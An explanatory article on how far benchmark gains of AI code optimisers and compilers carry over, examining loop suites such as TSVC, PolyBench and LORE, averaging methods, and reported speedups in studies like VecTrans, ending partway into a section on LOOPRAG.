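# Narrow benchmarks and how far measured AI gains in coding carry over to other tasks

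## What does a benchmark result tell you, and about which tasks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems that write computer code, and to measure tools that make existing code run faster. These tools include AI systems and ordinary compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. The tasks usually come from a small area of programming, such as short numerical loops from a compiler test suite or bug reports from a dozen Python projects. People then quote the result ("three times faster", "solves 70%") without the list of tasks, and read it as a fact about programs or coding in general. That reading is sometimes right, depending on which tasks the benchmark contains, how closely they resemble the tasks the reader cares about, and what evidence connects the two.

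### Basic terms

A *suite* is a published collection of benchmark programs or tasks meant to be used together. Some of the best-known suites for processors and compilers come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include vendors, universities and researchers. In May 2026 it released a new edition, SPEC CPU 2026, which has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the previous edition (SPEC, 2026). The new benchmarks include a Python interpreter and a neural machine translator.

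A *subset* is the part of a suite that a study runs or averages over. If four programs in a suite of thirteen fail to compile, the study's average covers a subset of nine.

A *kernel* is a short, compute-heavy piece of code, often a single loop nest, that someone has taken from a program or written for testing. One example is a loop that adds two long arrays of numbers element by element. A web browser contains many kernels but is not itself one.

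A *task class* is a group of tasks that share the features that decide whether a method works on them. Loops over arrays form one class, and bug fixes in Python libraries form another. Two programs can be in the same class for one method and in different classes for another. Vectorisation, for example, rewrites a loop so that one processor instruction handles several data items at once. It works very well on the array-adding kernel. It does little for a program that walks through a linked list, because each item contains the address of the next, so the processor has to fetch them one at a time. The two programs are therefore in different classes for vectorisation, even if they are written in the same language. The *coverage* of a benchmark is the range of task classes it tests.

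A system's *pass rate* is the share of tasks it gets right, which is separate from coverage. A model that repairs 60 of 100 bugs, as measured by the projects' own tests, has a pass rate of 60%.

The *baseline* is the version of the code, or the system, against which a study measures improvement: the program as it ran before the optimiser touched it, say, or last year's model. For running time, the comparison takes the form of a *speedup*:

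$$s = \frac{\text{running time of the baseline}}{\text{running time of the new version}}$$

A program that took 12 seconds and now takes 4 has a speedup of 3, usually written 3×. A value below 1 is a slowdown. SPEC uses the same kind of ratio to score whole computers. Its reference machine, a 2019 Lenovo server, took 37,556 seconds to run a benchmark that plays the board game Othello. A machine that takes about 2,956 seconds scores 12.70 on that benchmark.

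### Averaging speedups

Most studies run several programs and want one figure for the lot. The usual choice is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n speedups:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

The arithmetic mean of performance ratios can favour either of two systems, depending on which is the baseline. Suppose a new compiler halves the running time of one program and doubles that of another. Its speedups are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so it looks 25% faster than the old compiler. If the new compiler is the baseline instead, the old one's speedups are 0.5 and 2, and the old one looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, and in general it gives the same relative performance for any two machines whichever machine is the reference. Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended it for summarising such ratios in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*,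 and SPEC still uses it.

The geometric mean does not track total time, however, which is all that matters for some purposes. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, granted that the measure is consistent but called it "consistently wrong" and advised adding up the times instead. In his example, one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 seconds and 100 seconds. The geometric mean ranks the machines as equal because the products of their times are equal, but the first takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a teaching text, shows that two such machines would perform equally in practice only if a user ran the short program 100 times for every run of the long one.

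*War of the Benchmark Means* (Mashey, 2014), a set of lecture slides on the dispute over which mean to use, distinguishes two uses of a benchmark suite. An owner of a large computer who knows which programs it runs, and how often, can weight the measured times to match. Someone without that knowledge can treat the suite as a sample from a population of programs and estimate how speedups are distributed across that population. An average used this way should come with a measure of spread, and it assumes that the programs are representative, that there are more than a handful of them, and that the speedups vary little when the inputs change. The geometric mean is meant for this second use, and is a sensible summary of typical speedups when their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve.

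### Ten programs and two true figures

A benchmark result can depend heavily on which programs are tested. In a hypothetical example, the makers of an optimiser that vectorises loops test it on ten programs that each take 100 seconds at baseline.

| Programs | Baseline time, each | New time, each | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four loop kernels | 100 s | 33.3 s | 3× |
| Three pointer-heavy programs (lists, trees) | 100 s | 95.2 s | 1.05× |
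| Three programs that wait on the disk | 100 s | 100 s | 1× |

On the four loops the geometric mean is 3×. On all ten it is

$$(3^4 \times 1.05^3 \times 1^3)^{1/10} \approx 93.8^{1/10} \approx 1.57$$

Both figures are correct. The 3× figure suits someone whose work consists of loops like these four, while 1.57× suits someone who wants an average speedup across a mixed collection of programs. The table may still help the second person, because none of the ten programs speeds up by close to 1.57×. The logarithms of the speedups form two clusters, and their mean falls in the gap between them.

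Running all ten programs once, one after another, gives a third true figure of 1.39×, because the total time drops from 1,000 seconds to about 719. The unchanged programs take up most of the remaining time, which is the effect Amdahl's law describes for the parts of a single program.

The geometric mean weights every program equally, so the choice of programs determines how much each kind counts. With eight loops, one pointer-heavy program and one that waits on the disk, the same optimiser has an average speedup of about 2.42×. With two loops and four of each of the others, the average is 1.27×. Both lists are legitimate, and the loop-heavy one is a reasonable choice for a study of loops, but a summary of that study would mislead readers if it didn't mention loops.

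Blackburn, Diwan and colleagues (2016), in *The Truth, The Whole Truth, and Nothing But the Truth*, describe that step as a mismatch between the scope of a claim and the scope of the evaluation behind it. An evaluation's scope includes its programs, machines, method and data. A claim that goes beyond that scope is unsound unless the extension rests on established knowledge, however careful the measurements were. In the invented study, the evaluation supports a claim of "3× on four loop kernels", but its scope is too narrow to support "3× on programs".

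Dropping programs from the average can have the same effect, and it can hide outright failures. Hoefler (2017) gives a fictional example in a set of lecture slides. A compiler's developer presents results for three programs from the NAS suite, a collection of benchmarks for parallel computers, and the new compiler beats its rival on all three. A colleague then asks about two other programs, one of which crashed while the other ran 20% slower. The geometric mean still shows an 8% gain when the slower program is included, but the new compiler is 10% slower by total time because that program ran much longer than the rest.

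### Three inferences from one score

People who quote a benchmark result usually want to draw a conclusion about tasks that nobody ran. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do this, using terms from the theory of psychological testing. Each needs different support. Generalization goes from the tasks that were run to others in the same class. Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to others, and so from one class of tasks to other classes. Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task in the abstract, which here means a named ability such as "coding".

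Generalizing from the tasks run to their class is a statistical inference. If the four loops came from a collection of 150 similar ones, the inference depends on how well they represent the other 146. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that would be sufficient: the test items are independent of the system under test, they are independent random draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Benchmarks often don't meet the random-draw condition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling, even as part of the method.

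When the conditions hold, the calculation is routine. If we treat the ten invented programs as random draws from a large population and take logarithms, the textbook 95% interval around 1.57× runs from about 1.06× to 2.34×. That interval is wide, and with data this uneven it is only a rough guide. The four loops alone all show the same 3× gain, so the same formula gives an interval of zero width. Despite its apparent precision, this interval gives no information about pointer-heavy programs, because they had no chance of being sampled.

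Adding more loops would not help with that. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can fit generalisations that predict different results for the next case. "The optimiser speeds up programs", "it speeds up loops over arrays" and "it speeds up loops over arrays whose length is known in advance" may all fit the four results. Results from a thousand more loops from the same source, all with lengths known in advance, would fit all three as well. Telling the descriptions apart requires testing a program for which they predict different results.

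So generalizing a result from one task class to another requires evidence of *transfer*, meaning that a gain on one class also appears on a class that nobody targeted. The direct way to get this evidence is to run tasks from the other class. A tested explanation of the gain also provides some evidence. If code runs faster because it handles several array elements per instruction, the same method will probably speed up other array loops but not linked lists. A measurement can still overturn that expectation.

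Evidence of transfer can also support the claim that model A beats model B while undermining the claim that model A is right 90% of the time. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers long used to measure progress. On other image collections, the models' absolute scores fell sharply, but their ranking stayed largely the same. We can't safely assume that this pattern holds for code.

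Whether a result holds outside the study is a question of *external validity*, and it arises for settings as well as tasks. Blackburn and colleagues reprint a graph from a 2009 paper by Mytkowicz and colleagues, who compared the highest optimisation level of gcc, a standard C compiler, with the level below. The measured speedup changed with the size of the Linux environment variables, which are pieces of text that have no obvious connection to the program under test but shift its position in memory.

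The step from tasks to a named ability raises the problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Coding can't be measured directly, so someone has to decide what the word includes (fixing bugs, but also designing a program from nothing, reviewing a colleague's change or working out what a customer meant) and then argue that the tasks and the scoring rule represent it. Much of that argument is conceptual, and a larger sample would not settle it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames part of the problem as a question about content, namely whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the ability or only a subset that is easy to measure. Bug reports with ready-made tests are easy to score, which is one reason they are popular. For this step, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the benchmark problem capture what is essential to the task,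 that the data represent its various classes, and that the score reflect success at it. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the code unmaintainable is a problem for the last of these.

Reynolds's main point is that two steps can each be well supported without together supporting the conclusion. In his legal example, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings can be true even if the tool leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests, making a fifth of the final memos defective, because neither study measured omissions. The same mistake can happen with code when one team measures the speedup of some kernels, another measures how much time a different application spends in its own kernels, and a reader multiplies the two results even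 though the kernels differ.

Narrow coverage is a separate problem from leaked answers and noisy timings, which get more attention. If test answers leak into a model's training data, the score is too high even for the tasks in the benchmark, and using new tasks fixes this. Noisy timings make the score vary from run to run, and repeated runs reduce the effect of the noise. Neither fix widens the benchmark's coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to measure.

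## What do the loop suites used to test compilers contain, and what do they leave out?

Three collections of loops, TSVC, PolyBench and LORE, supply many of the test programs for AI systems that speed up code. Compiler researchers built all three to study how well compilers handle loops. That purpose explains most of what the collections contain and why they leave out large areas of ordinary programming.

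Loops are a natural target for optimisation because any saving inside a loop repeats with every pass, or *iteration*. A compiler can vectorise a loop, spread its iterations over several processor cores, or reorder them so that the data stay in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. These changes all alter the order in which the program reads and writes memory, and are legal only if the results stay the same.

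### When one iteration needs a value from another

The array-adding kernel is easy to vectorise because no iteration needs anything from another. A running total is different:

```c
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = a[i-1] + b[i];
```

Each iteration reads the element that the previous iteration wrote. Suppose `a` starts as all zeros and `b` as all ones. In the normal order, the loop writes 1, 2, 3, 4. A processor that handled four iterations at once would read four old elements of `a`, all zero, and write 1, 1, 1, 1. This link between iterations is called a *loop-carried dependence*, and a compiler that finds one of this kind normally leaves the loop as it is.

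Some links between iterations are harmless. If the line were `a[i] = a[i+1] + b[i]`, each iteration would read an element that a later iteration overwrites, so loading four old values before writing anything gives the right answer. Adding up an array also carries a value from one iteration to the next, but a compiler can keep four partial totals and combine them at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounding when the numbers are floating-point. *TSVC 2*, an update of TSVC from the University of Bristol, therefore has a "relaxed" setting that permits such reordering and a "precise" one that forbids it.

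A compiler has to work all this out before the program runs. If it can't rule out a harmful dependence, it has to assume there is one.

TSVC's loop s1113 contains an obstacle that a small rewrite removes:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = a[n/2] + b[i];
```

Every iteration reads the middle element of `a`, and the iteration halfway through overwrites it. For example, if the arrays have eight elements, with 10 in the middle position `a[4]` and ones throughout `b`, the correct results are 11 for positions 0 to 4 and 12 for positions 5 to 7, which use the new middle value. A processor that handled positions 4 to 7 together would read the old value for all four and write 11 to each, so positions 5 to 7 would be wrong.

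The middle element changes only once, though, and at a position that is easy to work out in advance. Cutting the loop there gives two loops, each with a constant in place of the troublesome read:

```c
int m = n/2;
float before = a[m];
for (int i = 0; i <= m; i++)
    a[i] = before + b[i];

float after = a[m];
for (int i = m + 1; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = after + b[i];
```

A compiler can now vectorise both loops as easily as the array-adding kernel, provided that `a` and `b` don't overlap in memory. In *VecTrans*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) use s1113 to illustrate a system in which a language model rewrites loops into forms that an ordinary compiler can vectorise. They report that conventional compilers fail to vectorise the original loop even at a high optimisation level, and that their model makes the split shown here.

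### TSVC

David Callahan, Jack Dongarra and David Levine introduced the Test Suite for Vectorizing Compilers (TSVC) in 1988 in *Vectorizing compilers*, a report on how commercial compilers for supercomputers and smaller machines handled 100 Fortran loops. Later versions are in C and have about 150 loops. Loop s1113 is one of the additions, according to notes in the copy kept by LLVM, the open-source project behind the Clang compiler.

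Most of the loops have only a few lines, and each tests a particular ability. The comment on s1113 is "one iteration dependency on a(LEN/2) but still vectorizable". Another loop, s111, looks like the running total above but moves two places at a time, so it writes only odd-numbered elements and reads only even-numbered ones. A compiler passes the test by detecting that there is no real dependence. LLVM sorts the loops into folders such as control flow, indirect addressing and node splitting. This helps compiler developers because a failure points to the ability that needs work.

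The code around the loops is artificial. The arrays have fixed sizes and are in memory from the start. In LLVM's copy, the loop s1113 runs 400,000 times by default because a single run is too short to time. After each repetition, the program calls a dummy function so that the compiler can't discard the results as unnecessary. LLVM also puts padding between the arrays to reduce the effect of memory position on speed, an effect like the one that made gcc's measured speedup depend on environment variables. The padding makes the timings more consistent, but ordinary programs don't have it.

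The program checks the answers by adding up the elements of the arrays that the loop changed and printing the total, to six significant digits by default. A tester can compare this checksum with the one from an unoptimised version. The naive treatment of s1113 would change the total in the eight-element example from 91 to 88. But a rewrite could pass with the right numbers in the wrong places, or with a tiny error in one element of a long array. *TSVC 2* was a response to faults in an older C version, in which some loops wrote past the ends of arrays and compilers could distort the timings by merging the setup and checksum code into the tests.

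### PolyBench and LORE

PolyBench has 30 numerical programs, including matrix multiplication, equation solvers, an edge-detection filter and a simulation of heat spreading through a solid. Its purpose, according to Colorado State University's *PolyBench/C* page, is to standardize how kernels are run and monitored across publications. That purpose doesn't require the 30 programs to be representative of numerical software, let alone of software in general.

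All of the suites consist of *static control parts*. *LOOPRAG* (Zhi, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines these as stretches of code that contain only `for` loops and `if` conditions and have no effects on anything outside. The loop limits and conditions must be affine functions of the loop counters and fixed parameters, meaning sums of constant multiples of these, plus a constant, such as 2i + n + 1. If the array positions are also affine, a tool can work out which iteration touches which element before the program runs. It can then treat the iterations as points in a grid and search for a faster order to run them in. This is the *polyhedral* method, from which PolyBench takes its name.

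A typical example is `syrk`, which multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and adds the result to another matrix. Because the result is symmetric, the program computes only a triangular half of it. A tool can cut that triangle into blocks of 32 by 32 elements, reorder the loops inside each block to make better use of the cache, and give different blocks to different cores.

PolyBench can write out the full contents of the result arrays, which allows a stricter check than a checksum, and its documentation explains how to produce a reference copy with compiler optimisation switched off. For timing, a script runs a program five times, drops the fastest and slowest runs, and checks that the other three agree to within 5%.

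The computations in PolyBench differ between versions. The notes to Ohio State University's *PolyBench/C 4.2.1 (beta)* (2016) list errors in version 3.2 that changed the work being timed. A mistyped limit made `syrk` do twice the intended number of operations. A missing loop in `lu`, which factorises a matrix, roughly halved its work. In `adi`, an equation solver, an off-by-one error removed a dependence between two stages, so a tool could divide the whole program into blocks. A large speedup on the old `adi` might therefore come from blocking that the correct computation doesn't allow.

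LORE, the Loop Repository for the Evaluation of Compilers, is closer to everyday code. Its makers collected many C `for` loops from libraries, real applications and popular benchmarks, and ran each one separately. According to UC Irvine's *Improving Automatic Vectorization* page, the project behind LORE also planned a repository of code fragments to train a search engine that picks optimisations. If the same loops are used for training and testing, the results give little evidence of performance on new loops.

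LORE covers loops better because it takes them from real programs. But the extracted loops leave out the code that allocated their arrays and whatever else the program was doing while they ran.

The answer check matters more when a language model rewrites the code, because the model may produce code that only looks equivalent. Zhi and colleagues, who use all three suites, therefore add tests designed to reach unusual cases. Zheng and colleagues follow their tests with Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that two versions of a function do the same thing, though it sometimes runs out of time.

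### Loops in real applications

*An Evaluation of Vectorizing Compilers* (Maleki, Gao and colleagues, 2011) tested three compilers (GCC, Intel's ICC and IBM's XLC) on 151 synthetic loops, two large scientific applications and eight multimedia applications. The compilers vectorised 45–71% of the synthetic loops but "only a few loops from the real applications".

All of this code was in loops, so the gap arose within what a casual reader would call a single class of task. The 45–71% also depends on which abilities TSVC tests and how many loops it includes for each, because every loop counts equally. A perfect score may not be possible, because comments in LLVM's copy mark some loops as "not vectorizable".

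Fixed array sizes are one likely reason for the gap. Sakib, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Vectorization Capabilities of Different Compilers for X86 and ARM CPUs*, point out that scientific programs usually allocate their arrays while running and that the number of iterations often depends on the input. They changed TSVC's loops so that array sizes and iteration counts were no longer known at compile time. Current compilers then vectorised between 46% and 54% of the 151 loops on an Intel processor, and between 47% and 56% on an ARM processor. Each compiler therefore still failed to vectorise about half the loops in a suite that dates from the 1980s. These figures can't be used to measure progress since 2011, because both the loops and the compilers had changed.

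Sakib and colleagues also found that vectorised code was not always faster. Two compilers used vector instructions to build an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), but their code ran no faster than code without them. The share of loops a compiler vectorises is therefore a weak guide to how fast its code runs, even on the suite.

### What is missing

Most software contains code that these suites barely cover. PolyBench consists of static control parts, which by definition exclude much of that code, and LORE includes only `for` loops.

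*Linked data structures*, such as the linked lists that resist vectorisation, are the clearest omission. TSVC's closest equivalent is a group of eight loops with indirect access, such as one that reads `b[ip[i]]`, where the array `ip` lists the positions to visit. These loops are still easier to vectorise than a linked list, since the processor can read several entries of `ip` at once and fetch all the elements they point to. Yet in the test by Sakib and colleagues on the Intel processor, neither GCC nor Clang vectorised any of the eight, and Intel's own compiler vectorised two.

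The suites hardly test *memory allocation*, because the arrays are created before timing starts. A program that creates and discards millions of small objects may spend much of its time finding free memory. It can reduce that time by reusing objects or creating fewer of them, but not by reordering arithmetic.

*Recursion*, in which a function calls itself, is common in code that searches nested folders or reads nested text. The calls produce the repetition, so a tool that looks for a loop with a counter and an upper limit finds none. Some computations can be written either way. PolyBench includes a dynamic-programming kernel that fills in a table with `for` loops, but such a tool would miss the same computation written as a recursive function.

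*Input and output* are absent from the timed part of the suites, since TSVC prints its checksum only after stopping the clock. Faster arithmetic does not shorten the time a program spends waiting for a disk or a remote server. Making fewer requests or doing other work during the wait would help.

A *lock* lets only one thread, or strand of execution, change shared data at a time. If eight threads are waiting for one lock, the solution may be to divide the data so that they no longer compete. That requires knowing which threads share which data. The loops in TSVC and PolyBench start out as single-threaded code, so they don't test this.

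A compiler usually handles one file at a time, so it has less information when code is spread over many files. If a loop calls a function in another file, the compiler may have to assume that the function could change the arrays. TSVC's dummy function depends on the compiler being unable to see inside it, so *TSVC 2* has to leave link-time optimisation, which lets a compiler look across files, switched off. An AI system working on a large project also has to find the slow code, whereas PolyBench already marks the kernel.

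These are reasons to expect little from a loop method, but measurements can overturn them, since ordinary programs can contain some loops that suit it. In *Vectorizing SPECint95*, Asanović tried vector execution on eight integer programs from SPEC's 1995 suite, a kind of code most people regarded as unsuitable for it. Half of them ran significantly faster, in some cases after small changes to the source, and the geometric mean speedup over all eight was 1.32×. The vector hardware gave large speedups, but only on limited portions of the running time.

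### Learning from one suite

A suite's contents matter even more when a tool learns from them. Compilers use *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to make many choices, such as whether to vectorise a loop. Experts traditionally wrote these rules by hand. Machine learning later made it possible to derive them from measured examples, although *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that experts still had to decide which features of a program to give the model.

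Cummins, Petoumenos and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Benchmarks for Predictive Modeling*, tested whether such rules carry over, using models that chose whether to run a small parallel program on the main processor or the graphics processor. Models trained on one suite often chose badly for programs from another. The researchers attributed this to the small number of available benchmarks, which left most kinds of program without a training example. They then trained a generator on open-source code and used it to write thousands more programs. A model that also trained on these programs made better choices.

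That result dates from a time when a compiler model might learn from a few dozen programs. *LOOPerSet* (2025) now provides more than 28 million measurements from about 220,000 synthetic programs, built to vary as much as possible in structure. Language models read source code as text, without hand-picked features, and have already been trained on vast amounts of code. Narrow training data is therefore a less obvious worry for them than for the models of 2017.

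Zhi and colleagues found that existing loop generators lacked the variety needed to teach a language model how to combine several changes to a loop. One generator produced only loops with a single statement, so its output couldn't show how to merge two loops or split one. Their own generator controls eleven properties of a loop, including its depth, dependences and array accesses. But it produces only static control parts, and the 220,000 programs in *LOOPerSet* are all polyhedral too. Both datasets give a model far more practice on code like PolyBench's, but none on linked lists or locks.

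## How much does the choice of loops change a reported speedup?

Zheng and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 1.77× for VecTrans, their system for rewriting loops that compilers fail to vectorise. The average falls to about 1.31× when it includes the loops that VecTrans failed to improve, and to about 1.09× across the whole TSVC benchmark suite. Other systems' results change just as much with the suite, the input size or the baseline compiler. The language models in these loop studies date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but the choice of loops still affects the average in the same way.

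### How VecTrans rewrites a loop

VecTrans asks a language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments) for a new version of the loop in ordinary C, which then goes through several checks:

1. The model reviews its own code for errors and for remaining obstacles to vectorisation.
2. The compiler tries to build the code. It reports any errors, which loops it vectorised, and why it rejected the others.
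3. Unit tests run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The model writes these tests once, at the start. VecTrans makes sure that they pass when it compares the original with itself and fail when it swaps in a deliberately broken version.
4. Alive2 checks the two versions for equivalence before the compiler vectorises anything, while they are still similar enough to compare easily.

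The model uses this feedback to try again, up to 20 times. If it hasn't succeeded by then, VecTrans keeps the original code. The average function took 8.76 rounds and cost $0.012 in model fees. The compiler's reports were the most useful feedback. Without them, the share of loops vectorised fell from 46.2% to 21.2%, because the model often stopped early after wrongly predicting that its code would vectorise.

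One wrong rewrite passed both the tests and Alive2. Loop s481 updates one array until it reaches a negative number in another. The model's version checked for a negative number first and, if there was one, skipped every update, including those that should have come before it. The random test inputs were mostly positive, and Alive2 checks only a fixed number of iterations. Zheng and colleagues found the error themselves and counted the loop as a failure.

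### Which loops the 1.77× covers

Zheng and colleagues started with the 149 loops in their version of TSVC and selected the 50 that mainstream compilers and BiSheng, a compiler for Huawei's Kunpeng processors, failed to vectorise effectively. They added one function from Skia, Google's graphics library, which Chrome and Android use. VecTrans vectorised 23 of the 50 TSVC loops and the Skia function, a total of 24 out of 51.

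The 1.77× speedup appears to be the average for the 24 successes, although the abstract could be read as giving it for the whole hard set. Zheng and colleagues define speedup as the gain of the vectorised functions. Also, when they removed the compiler's reports, the number of successes fell by more than half, but the mean fell only from 1.77× to 1.74×. An average that included the failures would have fallen much further.

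Since VecTrans keeps the original code when it fails, a failed loop has a speedup of 1×. (This assumes that someone catches errors like the one in s481.) If the 27 failures count as 1×, the geometric mean over all 51 functions is

$$1.77^{24/51} \approx 1.31$$

For TSVC as a whole, the Skia function drops out and the 99 loops outside the hard set also count as 1×, because VecTrans would leave them alone:

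$$1.77^{23/149} \approx 1.09$$

Neither figure appears in the paper. The second assumes a mean speedup of 1.77× for the 23 TSVC successes, and correcting for the Skia function's 1.35× speedup leaves it the same to two decimal places. One of the paper's graphs covers the 29 functions that either VecTrans or a rival system vectorised. If 1.77× were the mean for those 29, the two figures would be about 1.38× and 1.1×.

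Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, report both kinds of average for a system that speeds up neural-network kernels on graphics processors (GPUs). Of 100 single-operation problems, 36 ran more than 3% faster, and the geometric mean speedup for those 36 was 2.54×. The mean for all 100 was 1.40×, which matches the result of the method above. Of 50 complete model architectures, 11 ran more than 3% faster, with a mean of 1.37× for those 11 and 1.07× for all 50.

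Averaging speedups over successes alone can also rank systems in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues tried two other models in VecTrans and reran an earlier system, LLM-Vectorizer, with DeepSeek-V3. The success counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column again counts each failure as a 1× speedup.

| System and model | Functions vectorised, of 51 | Mean over successes | Mean over all 51 |
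|---|---|---|---|
| VecTrans, DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 1.77× | 1.31× |
| VecTrans, Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1.87× | 1.28× |
| VecTrans, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 18 | 1.96× | 1.27× |
| LLM-Vectorizer, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 1.74× | 1.18× |

Among the three VecTrans rows, the model with the fewest successes has the highest published mean speedup. Zheng and colleagues note that the models produce similar code, with similar speedups, for the functions they vectorise. The means therefore differ mostly because each covers a different set of functions.

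The same effect can make a system look worse as it improves. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), GPU-kernel systems repaired their own code over several rounds. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. The kernels that one system fixed in its first round of repairs averaged 1.16×, which pulled the mean down. Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *KernelGenBench*, call this kind of average a "successful-set statistic" and warn against ranking methods by it alone. In their tests, the method with the highest average speedup (1.02×) solved 47% of the tasks, while the most accurate method solved 87% and averaged 0.78×.

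Benchmarks handle failed attempts differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks include loops derived from TSVC, reports the success rate beside the speedup and compares two set-ups only on kernels that both solve. *HPC-Bench* (2026) counts a failed attempt as zero. Zero makes sense if the user needs new code that works, for example because the old code won't run on a new machine. If the user can fall back on the old code, it is better to count a failure as 1×.

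### Which hard loops VecTrans could handle

VecTrans did best on loops that compilers reject because of unsafe memory dependences, such as s1113 with its awkward middle element. It vectorised 10 of these 13, and splitting the loop was the most effective rewrite. It managed only 13 of 33 loops in which the compiler couldn't identify a reduction variable, meaning a value such as a total or a maximum that the loop builds up as it goes. It had almost no success with the remaining groups, which include loops with an unknown number of iterations and loops that call other functions. (Six loops belong to two groups, so the groups add up to more than 50.)

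Four of the functions it did vectorise improved by less than 5%, and two became slower. Loop s442 uses a `switch` statement to pick one of several formulas. The rewritten version calculates all of them and discards the results it doesn't need, so it ran at 0.81× the original speed. At the other extreme, s293 reached 5.21×.

LLM-Vectorizer did well on loops that search for a maximum or minimum through a series of conditions, where VecTrans often failed, but VecTrans did better on loops with dependences between iterations. The gap of 24 successes to 15 therefore depends partly on how many loops of each kind TSVC includes.

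### A better compiler leaves less to gain

The 1.77× speedup also depends on using BiSheng as the baseline compiler. The mean speedup was 1.42× with Clang, 1.41× with GCC, and 1.2× with Intel's compiler. In each case, the same compiler built both the original and the rewritten functions.

Part of the reason is that the hard set wasn't equally hard for all four compilers. The latest versions of GCC and Clang could already vectorise the original s112, so they benefited much less from rewriting it. Zheng and colleagues say that Intel's compiler vectorises more loops on its own. They ran it on an Intel processor and the other three on a Kunpeng, so the hardware may also explain some of the difference. If the Intel mean covers the same functions, Intel's average speedup over all 149 TSVC loops would be only about 1.03×.

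The spread can be much wider for a single loop. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to vectorise s212, a loop that reads each element of an array just before the next iteration overwrites it. The new code was 2.09 times as fast as the Intel compiler's version, 7.35 times as fast as Clang's and 8.08 times as fast as GCC's. An eightfold speedup on this loop would therefore apply only to someone using that version of GCC.

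The problem also appears in a far newer paper. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a 4.47× speedup for a set of GPU kernels against the benchmark's official baseline, and 11.2× for the same kernels against a standard compiler setting on the developers' own machines. Most of the difference arises because the standard setting is about 2.11 times slower than the official baseline, and the rest comes from a difference in timing. The developers treat the official comparison as the authoritative one.

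### Easy loops can get slower

Taneja and colleagues gave GPT-4 all 149 loops, not just the hard ones, and asked it to write the vector instructions itself, whereas VecTrans leaves that to the compiler. GPT-4 had up to 100 attempts per loop, and for 125 loops at least one version passed a checksum test. Using Alive2 and some extra techniques of their own, the researchers then verified 57 loops as correct for a limited number of iterations and showed 61 to be wrong, with 31 undecided.

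The abstract reports speedups of 1.1× to 9.4×. The researchers measured speed only for the 57 verified loops, and the range omits loops where GPT-4's code was slower than the compiler's. Most of those slowdowns were on loops that compilers already vectorise well because they have no awkward dependences or conditions. GPT-4 did best on loops that compilers tend not to vectorise, such as those that combine dependences with conditions.

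A test limited to hard loops can't reveal this kind of harm. That would matter a great deal for a tool that rewrites every loop in a program, but it matters little for VecTrans, which is meant to work only on loops the compiler has already rejected.

### The case for testing only hard loops

Leaving out the loops that compilers already handle makes sense when studying what compilers miss and whether a language model can supply it. Adding 99 untouched loops lowers the mean speedup from 1.31× to 1.09× but provides no new information about the model. The 1.09× figure is also no better as an estimate for ordinary programs, because the share of hard loops in TSVC reflects its purpose as a compiler test.

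Zheng and colleagues can also point out that their primary measure of success is coverage, the share of hard functions that VecTrans vectorises. This measure includes the failures, and VecTrans vectorised 24 of the 51 functions. In 15 of the 27 failures, the model concluded that vectorising the loop would bring no benefit. If it was right, even a perfect tool would not have vectorised those loops.

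This defence works for the choice of the 50 loops, because the researchers picked them by how compilers behaved, not by how VecTrans performed. It doesn't justify averaging over only the 24 successes, since VecTrans's own results determined which loops those were. Someone with a hard loop to speed up needs to know both that the chance of success is roughly even and that the typical gain is 1.77× if it works.

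Sets of hard loops also help track progress, if someone keeps them up to date. *VecTrans* lists complex conditions as the most common obstacle among its failures. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes a newer model, trained to write vector code, that handles loops with data-dependent branches, which Clang and GCC typically don't vectorize. An average over all loops could easily hide that improvement.

The way the loops were selected has to be stated next to the speedup. *Retrofitting Control Flow Graphs in LLVM IR for Auto Vectorization* (2025) presents a vectoriser that doesn't use AI. It improved performance by 15% on average on TSVC loops, and by 27% on image-processing code that its developers had rewritten and that existing compilers fail to vectorise. Without those details about the code, the 27% would look like evidence that the method works better on real applications than on synthetic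 loops.

### LOOPRAG on three suites

Zhi and colleagues tested their system, LOOPRAG, on PolyBench, TSVC and LORE, so their results show how one method's speedup varies between benchmark suites. LOOPRAG searches its collection of synthetic loops for ones that resemble the target. It gives a language model three of these, together with faster versions produced by Pluto, a polyhedral optimiser. The model writes several candidates, then tries again using feedback from the compiler, the tests and a speed ranking. LOOPRAG keeps the fastest version that passes the tests.

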